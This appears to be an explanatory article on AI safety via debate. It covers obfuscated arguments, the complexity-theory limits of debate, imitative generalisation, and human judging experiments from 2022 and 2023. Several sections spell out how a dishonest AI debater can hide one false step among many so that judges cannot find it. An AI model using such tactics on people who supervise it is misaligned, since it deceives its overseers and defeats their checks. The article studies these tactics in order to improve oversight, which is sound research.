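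### What makes an argument obfuscated

Under Barnes and Christiano's definition, both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is wrong, and neither knows where the flaws are. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but the argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find any of them. The honest debater can therefore say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

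Later papers describe the problem in slightly different ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a case in which exactly one subclaim is false and the opponent can do no better than guess which. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a dishonest debater who can produce an argument with little effort, while the honest debater has to solve an intractable problem to win. This is the reverse of the hope behind debate, which was that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

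Judges can't just reject obfuscated arguments, because an honest argument can look the same. Suppose both debaters know that a conclusion is correct, but the argument for it is long and conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any of its many steps is wrong. Again, a random search would be unlikely to find a flaw if there were one. The dishonest debater claims that the argument contains enough flaws to invalidate it, but that they are too hard to locate.

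| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument, falsely accused |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Wrong | Right |
| What its defender says | A flaw is too unlikely to worry about | A flaw is too unlikely to worry about |
| What the opponent says | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
| What the judge finds on checking one step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

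Because the judge does not know whether the conclusion is right, the only useful difference is in the last row, and telling "always" from "almost always" takes a great many checks. A fixed policy does not help much either. Trusting every unrefuted argument lets obfuscated arguments win, while distrusting them all lets a dishonest debater defeat any long honest argument by complaining about it.

The definition also requires that the honest debater cannot persuade the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw in an argument by now. This matters because failing to find a mistake is sometimes good evidence that there isn't one. If a careful proofreader finds no spelling mistakes on a page, for example, there are probably none. The honest debater may fail to persuade the judge because the claim is untrue, or because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true. The honest debater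 may also know it only from having seen many similar cases, which is hard to convey in a debate.

### A number that is hard to factor

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. RSA Laboratories published it as a challenge, and in 2020 nobody knew the two primes. Fast tests can still show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

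The honest debater runs one of these tests, gets the answer "composite", and offers a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly.

The dishonest debater chooses a number X and makes two separate claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the debater picks X so that, as far as either side can tell, the two are about equally likely to be true.

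A debater who knew which claim to dispute for any X could factor the number. The smaller prime must be less than 2<sup>1024</sup>, so about a thousand correct choices, each halving the range, would identify it. An honest debater who cannot factor RSA-2048 can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps of the honest proof.

If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they eventually reach a statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Such statements are always correct in the honest argument, and they are correct in the dishonest one except in the very rare cases when the debate reaches one of the factors.

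*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the whole range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. At most two of these claims can be false, so if there are a million intervals and the debate has time to examine one, an honest debater choosing at random has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing the lie. The dishonest debater can make these claims with almost no work, because it doesn't need to know the factors.

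Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to name a factor would mean very little. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on problems like this. Barnes told Filan that the proof would be fairly short. A long proof would be more of a problem, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

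### One false step among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic, where each claim follows from the ones below it. "A ⇒ B" means "if A, then B" and is false only when A is true and B is false.

Suppose both debaters know that a statement F is false, and the dishonest debater has to defend it. The dishonest debater picks another statement, A, which neither debater can settle and which is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A ⇒ F. F follows from these two claims, so the honest debater can't object to the logic. Exactly one of the claims is false, because A ⇒ F is false if A is true and true if A is false.

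The dishonest debater next defends both claims in the same way, using two more unsettled statements, B and C. The debater supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. The debater supports A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). This gives the argument four leaves, which are claims with nothing beneath them. The table shows which leaves are true in each case.

| | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
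|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |

Each row has one false leaf. If A, B and C are like independent coin flips, the rows are equally likely, so each leaf has a 75% chance of being true.

The same step works at any depth. To defend a claim P, the dishonest debater picks an unsettled statement Q and asserts Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both assertions are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether Q is true.

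At depth 10 the argument has 1,024 leaves, of which 1,023 are true. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Recursion does no better if the honest debater has to guess at each fork, because the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is also 1 in 1,024. At depth 20 the debate is only twice as long, but the argument has more than a million leaves.

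The team's earlier rule changes do not help here. Cross-examination catches debaters who change what they mean, but this dishonest debater can commit to every statement at the start and never contradict it. Deducting points for choosing where the debate goes next makes things worse for the honest side. Under the earlier scoring, a debater loses one point per choice and gains twenty for exposing an error, so an honest debater who makes ten guesses gains about 0.02 points on average, for a net loss of almost ten. Training with that scoring would discourage the honest debater from challenging an argument it knows to be false.

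Giving the judge more time would not be enough either, unless the judge was also extremely accurate. A judge who makes a mistake on 1% of steps would wrongly reject about ten of the 1,024 steps in a correct argument, and would reject about eleven in the obfuscated argument. And if developers can check every step, they do not need a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that the debaters could write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could search them for flaws.

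### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

Neither factoring nor formal logic is much like the questions that people would want to ask an AI system. For the physics problems from *Thinking Physics*, Barnes and Christiano had an informal version of the same method:

1. Start with an answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
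3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it has enough substance to support your answer if everyone assumes it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. Then defend those arguments in the same way.

After many repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has acquired a large stock of false but relevant assumptions that make a false claim easy to defend. It is better off not knowing which of the subclaims are false, because in training its opponent would be a copy of the same model and could probably find any flaw that it could find itself.

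They wrote out arguments of this kind for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of questions in which the dishonest answers to the subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. For example, if the answers to two subquestions are both "yes", it should follow that something "speeds up". The flaw may be an implication that fails, or an answer that is obviously worse than the honest one.

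Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees except to look at every question. At the early forks, where an honest debater would have to choose a direction, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they were studying. One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, giving the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

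For comparison, they also drew parts of honest trees. Each had around 30 questions, with less than half of the argument filled in. The debaters hardly disagreed about individual leaves, and the biggest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

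Doubts this small add up quickly in a conjunctive argument. If it has 30 independent steps, a judge who is 99% sure of each one should be only about 74% sure that they are all correct. A dishonest opponent can sound generous by granting each step a 96% chance of being true, but that implies only a 29% chance that the whole argument is sound.

Another difficulty was that knowing the right answer, and even knowing roughly why it was right, was not enough to produce an argument that would survive at every point. An honest argument tree for a problem about three icebergs had more than 20 questions, with only one branch expanded far enough to reach a leaf. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those questions. To avoid this, the honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to include all the forces on the iceberg (gravity, buoyancy in water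 and the slight buoyancy in air).

Dishonest debaters could use the same tactic in free-text debates, so the structured format was not the cause. It was harder to tell how much the tactic helped them there, because they already had many other ways to be evasive.

### How much the team had shown

The logic example proves that obfuscated arguments can exist, but the evidence that people can reliably produce them in ordinary language was informal. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she and her colleagues had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She was pessimistic herself, but she did not think they had established the problem firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it.

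A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. They had not done so systematically. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the people who judged the flaws hard to find had designed the arguments to hide them. A fairer test would mix these arguments with honest ones of similar length, give them to physicists who had not seen them, and count how often the physicists found the error. Even if the physicists succeeded, that would not entirely settle the matter, because models might become better than people at writing obfuscated arguments.

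Later papers tend to make more confident claims. Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode when a debate is meant to give the same result as examining the full argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and suggest that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The pipes debate fits that description, because Barnes was trying to win an ordinary debate when she got stuck. The physics trees fit it less well, because the people who wrote them were following a recipe. Neither example involved training a model, so neither could show whether training would lead a debater to obfuscate.

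*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in hidden-passage debates. But this setting is a weak test, because the problem depends on neither side being able to locate the error, and debaters who can read the passage can often settle a dispute by quoting a line from it.

### Can a judge recognise one?

Honest arguments can also have the most obvious warning signs, length and complexity. The partial honest trees were already long, and a mistake in any of many places could have ruined them. A judge who penalised long arguments would often penalise a debater for explaining a difficult subject in steps a layperson could follow.

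Another possible sign of an obfuscated argument is that it does not reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, though this may also be true of an honest debater's argument. Experts use shortcuts from instinct and experience. In front of a judge, they have to justify those shortcuts or do without them, so their argument can look very different from the thinking that led them to the answer.

Experts can sometimes sense that an argument takes an odd approach. Barnes told Filan that she would be suspicious if someone approached a mechanics problem through forces when an argument about energy would usually be simpler. In quantum physics, which she knew less about, she would have no idea which approaches were normal. A judge who knows less than the debaters is in the same position. An obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge, and the honest debater may find it very suspicious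 but still be unable to explain why.

A reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step but might fail for the same reason. The best evidence of obfuscation is often something like "I have done a lot of physics problems, and this approach usually makes a mess." A debater who says this may be right, but the knowledge comes from patterns in many past cases, so the judge cannot check it step by step.

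In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues dealt with questions that are too hard in a different way. They wanted judges to reward debaters who admitted ignorance and could show that it was justified. In a game, a debater can show this by playing on. Suppose one side says that the game is too long to decide in 100 moves. It then tries to delay losing while the other side tries to win quickly. If the other side wins within 100 moves, the question was not too hard.

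A debater who claims to know that an argument has a flaw, but not where, has no comparable way to prove it. Each further step the judge checks will probably be correct, whether or not the complaint is honest. The judge cannot accept the complaint without proof, because dishonest debaters would then make it about every argument they could not refute. Irving and his co-authors had recognised that debate would be useless if the best strategy was always to say that nobody can know.

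Debaters could also write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and quote each other's text during the debate. A reader suggested this to Barnes and Christiano, who agreed that it would work and thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. But it works only when the debaters can write down the whole argument. The original hope was that a short debate could establish the truth of an argument far too long for anyone to write.

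*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to test the dishonest debater instead of the argument. In the factoring example, the honest debater multiplies two primes and gives the product to a copy of the opponent that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that the product has no factors in a range that contains one, the honest debater can reveal the factor. This exposes an opponent who claims that a number has no factors in a range when it cannot tell whether that is true.

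The test requires that the honest debater can create problems with a "trapdoor", a secret answer known to whoever made the problem, and that the opponent can't tell these problems from the ones that come up in real debates. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. For some problems of this type, it is hard to create even one example with a known answer. A commenter raised the more basic objection that the fresh copy could just answer "I don't know". The judge would need a reason to think the new problem was about as hard as the original to count that answer against the copy. The reply conceded that nobody knew how to make this idea precise in a useful way.

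Another commenter on the same post was more hopeful, because an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many steps without an obvious contradiction. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult for many subjects, and researchers might be able to identify those subjects in advance. The reply was that factoring has an unusually wide gap between finding nothing and finding the answer. Someone would need to show that such gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that the honest debater could exploit.

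By 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had stopped trying to distinguish correct arguments from flawed ones whose errors neither debater could find. In their prover-estimator protocol, an argument loses if neither debater can locate a flaw in the other's position, so some correct arguments also lose.

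## What researchers concluded in 2021, and where they turned

In December 2020 that redesign was years away, and Barnes and Christiano responded to obfuscated arguments by expecting less of debate. They had wanted a method that could extract anything a model knows, including the foreseen consequences that led it to recommend a plan. They had hoped debate would do this whenever the correct answer had a supporting argument whose individual steps a person could follow, even if the whole argument was far too long to read.

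Barnes and Christiano now thought that a judge could trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. This works for short arguments and for robust ones, which fail only when many of their steps are wrong. If a conclusion holds unless at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of exposing a bad argument, however long it is. But if a single wrong step among 1,024 is enough to overturn the conclusion, the same confidence takes 1,014 checks. Debate might still help people verify arguments they could not understand unaided, but only if the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough.

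### Why limited debaters lose most of debate's reach

They also stated the limit in terms of complexity theory. If the debaters can solve only problems in P, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power, and Arthur, a king who can run only polynomial-time algorithms but can toss coins. Merlin gives Arthur one written proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a way of checking that meets two conditions:

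- When the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the answer is no, every proof Merlin could write makes Arthur accept with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check with new coin tosses. Without the coins, MA would be the same as NP, and many complexity theorists suspect that the two are equal even with them. In the 2018 paper, NP was the class for a judge who checks a single system's answer, so the analogy suggests that adding an opponent with limited computation helps the judge very little.

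The reason is that the opponent in the 2018 theorem has unlimited computation, so it always chooses the right branch of the argument to dispute. A limited opponent may have an efficient method for finding the error, but then a computer checking the written argument could run the same method. Without such a method, the opponent can only guess, and Barnes pointed out to Filan that developers could then remove it and pick branches at random. In both cases, debate reduces to one argument and a checker that can make random choices.

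That argument may be far too long to write out. In a game of a hundred moves with two options each, a written proof that White can force a win might have to cover every sequence of Black's fifty moves, and there are 2<sup>50</sup> of these, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Debate was supposed to let the judge follow only one of these sequences.

Barnes told Filan that the formal proof of the link to MA had become "a bit of a headache". The reasoning is fairly simple for a conjunctive argument, in which every step has to be right, but less clear for an argument in which any one of several reasons would be enough. She was not sure the team had got everything right.

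Barnes and Christiano agreed that having the debaters write out their full arguments beforehand would work, but it has the same limit. The time it takes grows in proportion to the length of the argument, so debate could solve only problems in MA, rather than all those in PSPACE as they had originally hoped.

Researchers knew that real debaters would have limited computation, but hoped that a trained model would have concepts that let it solve problems that would be exponentially large in human terms, and that debaters could unpack only the parts a judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano now called this overly optimistic. Their experience with physics experts suggested that people are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

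### Knowledge that does not come in steps

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning through explicit steps, as in logic or computation, and learning a pattern from many examples. Debate suits explicit reasoning because recursion needs steps to narrow down, but it is much less suited to a belief justified only by its past success.

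Suppose a model has learned that energy arguments usually solve a certain kind of physics problem more reliably than arguments about forces. To defend this in a debate, it could state how often the rule worked in each half of its training data, then let its opponent dispute either figure. This is the halving trick from the prime-counting example, and it works only if the debaters have the figures. Barnes explained to Filan that an efficient model will have discarded them. Training strengthened the rule because it kept working, but left the model with no record of the individual successes and failures.

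### The same weakness in iterated amplification

Christiano had earlier proposed a related method, iterated amplification, which has no opponent. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions and giving them to copies of a model. For a question about where to go on vacation, one copy might compare climates, another look up flights and a third check passport rules. The person combines their answers, and developers train a new model to imitate the whole team. Copies of the new model then answer subquestions in the next round, so each new model learns to imitate a process with more layers of subquestions.

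Here the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a bad split of the question, which Barnes and Christiano described as one that includes questions the model does not know how to answer. In the factoring example, a person could give each copy one of the million intervals to check. Each copy reports that its interval almost certainly contains no factor, and the person wrongly concludes that there are none, even though nearly all the reports are correct. Supervisors cannot always tell a bad split from a good one that leads to a correct answer without unpacking the entire tree of questions.

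This made the finding more important to Barnes than a problem with debate alone. She told Filan that she did not really expect anyone to train AI systems using debate, and thought Christiano didn't either. They studied debate because it was easier to think about and test than amplification. Acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, since none of them should know the whole context, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. If dishonesty could win a debate, they expected amplification to have a corresponding flaw. She thought Irving was more inclined to use something like debate itself.

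### Learning the prior

For knowledge that comes from examples, the researchers turned to a method from Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), published five months before the debate update. They later renamed it imitative generalisation. Barnes uses photographs of dogs to explain it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021).

A prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. A neural network has one in effect, because its design and training favour some patterns over others, but that prior may be nothing like a person's. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network may learn to identify huskies by a lot of white in the lower half of the picture. That rule fits the photographs as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but it fails when a husky stands on grass. People who know dogs but not the breeds would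 still find the description of the animal far more plausible.

Learning the prior uses that human judgement in training. D stands for the labelled photographs, D′ for the unlabelled ones, and z for a written guide to recognising breeds.

1. People judge how plausible a guide is before they see D, and how probable each label in D would be if the guide were correct. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, since people could not make enough of them.
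2. Developers search for the guide with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). The first term is the guide's plausibility, and the sum covers every photograph x in D with its label y.
3. People use the winning guide to label a sample of photographs from D′.
4. A model learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest of D′.

If the snow guide and the wolf guide predict the known labels equally well, the method picks the one with the higher human prior. The model never has to generalize from D to D′ by itself, because in step 4 it trains on a random sample of the photographs it will have to label.

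With a superhuman system, D would contain questions people can answer and D′ the questions they can't. Ordinary training on D might teach a model to answer as a person would, even when it had learned enough to give a better answer. Researchers hoped the guide would hold what the model had learned, so that people using it could answer as if they had learned from all the same data. The guide would also fill the gap in debate, because debaters could consult it instead of arguing about how well energy arguments had worked across the training data. A dispute would end either in a step of reasoning or in a lesson from the data already recorded in the guide.

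Nobody knew what such a guide should look like. It had to be able to capture everything a network could learn, yet people had to be able to understand it and developers had to be able to search for it efficiently. Describing what a vision model has learned would take a great deal of text, and text might not convey knowledge of protein folding at all. Barnes also considered using a neural network with notes on what each part detects. But notes that mislabelled a snow detector as a husky detector would still fit the labelled photographs, so people would have to notice that the network's structure made the notes implausible. A guide containing only an instruction to copy a big neural network's answers would fit too, and people using it would still be trusting the network as before.

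Obfuscated arguments made this harder as well. Christiano had first imagined a guide much larger than a neural network, which people could use only with the help of amplification or debate. He later told a reader that he had moved away from this idea, partly because of the kind of problem described in the debate update. He now expected the guide to be about as large as the network, and conceded that finding one might be "just a reframing of the original problem". He also agreed with another reader that the method could ensure only good average behaviour. A model that very rarely gave a disastrous answer might get through training unnoticed. Barnes described imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

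In 2019, Irving and Askell argued for human experiments because the main uncertainty was about human judges. The new uncertainty was about how neural networks generalise, which researchers cannot study by using people in place of networks. Barnes and Christiano therefore thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably teach them more than further human studies. By April 2021 Barnes was no longer working on debate, and by December, when Filan interviewed Christiano, Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center. Barnes still wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, and in 2025 other researchers called for new human experiments.

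### The case for staying with debate

Other researchers were less discouraged. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, discussed the finding in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of research. In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Shah (2021) agreed that the problem also affected amplification but was unsure whether it would matter in practice. Shah thought that whatever techniques researchers use to make models robust ought to help, but did not say which ones or how. Shah also described feeling "very confused" about the question.

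Nine days later, in *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called debate probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research. He thought the physics problems made debate look worse than it was. They are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with PhDs in physics, and someone who can solve one in one way often cannot assess a different approach. Confusing arguments about such problems are therefore weak evidence about debate on subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Leading physicists might be able to find the flaws in these arguments with a few weeks' practice. This is a reasonable objection to the evidence, which Barnes herself thought was "not very solid".

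Ngo also wanted debaters to make predictions that someone could test. People argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics. The scientific and industrial revolutions came soon after they also began to rely on testing predictions. If the worry is that an AI system will take harmful actions, the disputes that matter are about consequences people can verify. Testable predictions would help most when a small, safe test can settle the dispute, and much less when a plan's harm appears only after people have carried it out.

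Ngo's other objection was that Barnes and Christiano expected too much. Even a fully cooperative person cannot put all their knowledge into words, so debate would be useful if it could reliably extract part of what a model knows. To prevent a catastrophe, debate only has to be accurate enough to detect one. Debate was already known to fail on some problems, such as those built on cryptography, and Ngo thought the open question was how many important problems are like that. But Ngo's optimism also rested on the idea that one line of debate is good evidence about all the others, because superhuman debaters will have a good idea of what the others contain. This idea fails for obfuscated arguments, where the debaters lack that knowledge.

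In the comments on Ngo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, raised a separate worry about the judge. He argued that people developed their ability to recognise good arguments while facing persuasion by other people, and that this ability will fail against a much stronger search for convincing sentences. Early search engines had a similar weakness. Counting how often a page used the word "omelet" was a good way to find recipes until spammers filled their pages with it.

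Ngo agreed that debate would eventually fail in this way, but hoped it would first help researchers find a method that works for more capable systems. Ngo had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified. Another commenter suggested having people judge each step separately, like lines of a mathematical proof. That could protect a judge from an overwhelming speech, but the small steps of an obfuscated argument already look right when judged one at a time.

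## Human judges and hidden stories, 2022 and 2023

Barnes and Christiano had expected machine-learning experiments to teach them more than further human studies, but the next debate experiments used people again. A group at New York University wanted to measure whether judges who read arguments for both sides get more questions right than judges who don't, which OpenAI's team had not tested. To do this, the group needed hundreds of hard questions with known answers.

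The experiments took their stories and questions from a reading test. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, mostly science fiction stories. The question writers had to read a whole text before writing about it. Five people tried each question with only 45 seconds to skim or search the text, while others answered it after reading everything. The questions that most of the rushed readers got wrong form the hard subset, about half of the total. Three new readers with unlimited time voted on the answer to each question in a sample of this subset, and their votes were right 89.1% of the time.

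Researchers can make anyone an expert on questions like these by having them read the story, while people who haven't read it remain laypeople. Julian Michael, who later led one of the studies, explains the reasoning in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). If a protocol lets laypeople judge as well as experts, that is some evidence that it would let experts supervise a system that knows more than they do.

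### Quotations helped and arguments did not

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read stories and defend assigned answers. For each answer, a writer could use up to 500 characters and attach one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a 10-cent bonus whenever a judge picked a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents when the judge picked an incorrect one they had defended. They produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers.

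The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could search the full story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. Accuracy depended slightly on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, so each condition has a range of accuracies.

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
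|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotations helped judges, but adding the arguments gave no further benefit. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them because they found them misleading. Judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

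This was barely a debate, because neither writer saw what the other had written, so neither could expose a lie. Parrish and colleagues suspected this was the problem, so they added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (October 2022).

New writers each attacked one of the existing arguments. In one story, an alien ship has captured some humans, and the question asks for the ship's main concern. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer suggested, based on "context clues", that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

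The researchers also chose their judges more carefully this time, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot. Judges had five minutes for each decision and could abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised that threshold to 75%. The table gives the results after the rebuttals.

| Abstaining pays below | Judges saw the story and | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
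|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments made no significant difference under either set of bonuses. With the weaker incentive to abstain, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong. With only sixteen judges, the study could have missed a small benefit, but its results show no sign of one.

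Bad writing does not seem to explain the result. When Parrish and colleagues reread four of the stories and graded everything written about them, each type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly answered the argument they were attacking. They did notice that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to real disagreement. They concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

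### A judge who never sees the story

Michael and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier studies, tried again in 2023 and took the story away from the judge. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* they recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. They used only hard questions about fiction, and dropped any that readers thought a sentence or two of the story could settle. A debate went like this:

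1. The judge reads the question and two answers, and says how likely each one is. In 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55%.
2. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, so that neither can build on the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. Each speech has at most 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software checks against the story.
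4. After each round the judge updates the probabilities, then either continues or stops.

The judge's score is log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gives the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. This is a proper scoring rule, like the one OpenAI's team had chosen for debaters, with a small penalty for continuing. The penalty stops judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen the whole story. A debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability the judge gives that debater's answer.

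For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single adviser who had read the story. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge knew which answer the adviser was defending but not whether it was correct. Advisers could write and quote twice as much per round as one debater, so the judge could see as much text as in a debate. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

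They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were human throughout.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human expert | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

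With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points and took fewer rounds. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and with this many sessions, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers did not assign sessions to conditions at random. They added consultancy in June, four months after the debates had begun, and the participants changed over that time. The result was still narrowly significant after they allowed for differences between judges.

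The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops immediately scores −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. Judges in the other conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but they lost points for extra rounds and lost many points when they were confident and wrong. A judge who gives the correct answer a 1% chance loses 6.6 points. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

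### Better debaters, better verdicts?

Supporters of debate need it to keep working as the debaters improve. When practised humans argued instead of GPT-4, the judges' error rate was lower in debate (16% rather than 22%) but higher in consultancy (26% rather than 20%). Supporters would hope for this pattern, since a better liar should mislead judges more when nobody is there to object.

The evidence for the pattern is thin, though. Neither change was statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the student debaters in more than skill. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. It was also bad at lying, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the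 time, but they were right only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges could often catch its clumsy lies, but an honest adviser had no equally clear way to remove their doubts.

Michael and colleagues also examined the verdicts that judges got wrong. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond. The researchers thought that better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these errors. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which happened in 52% of mistakes. A more skilful adviser would make this problem worse.

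These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format, and better debating skills would help the dishonest side too. The two most accurate judges made no mistakes in 36 human debates, which suggests there was room for improvement. But according to slides from *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), the study had already taken many months of intensive work, and there might be few easy gains left on these questions. The overall figure of 84% was below the 90% that OpenAI's team had aimed for.

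### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues point to three differences from the 2022 studies. Judges could no longer look for the answer themselves, so they had to rely on the debaters. Judges could also ask questions. Finally, debaters could never be sure a claim would go unchallenged, because the judge could always ask for another round.

Some informal evidence suggests that judges' questions are important. In pilot debates where the judge stayed silent, judges' basic misunderstandings went uncorrected, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. Irving and Askell had seen something similar in their debates about computer science. But the researchers made all their changes at once, and the participants' skill and training changed too, so the study cannot show which change mattered.

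The comparison had also changed. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and quotations from both sides. The 2023 study tested whether a judge does better with two opposed experts than with one unreliable expert. Both results could be true. A judge in 2023 who saw only the debaters' quotations might have done about as well as one who read the whole debate, but the study didn't test this.

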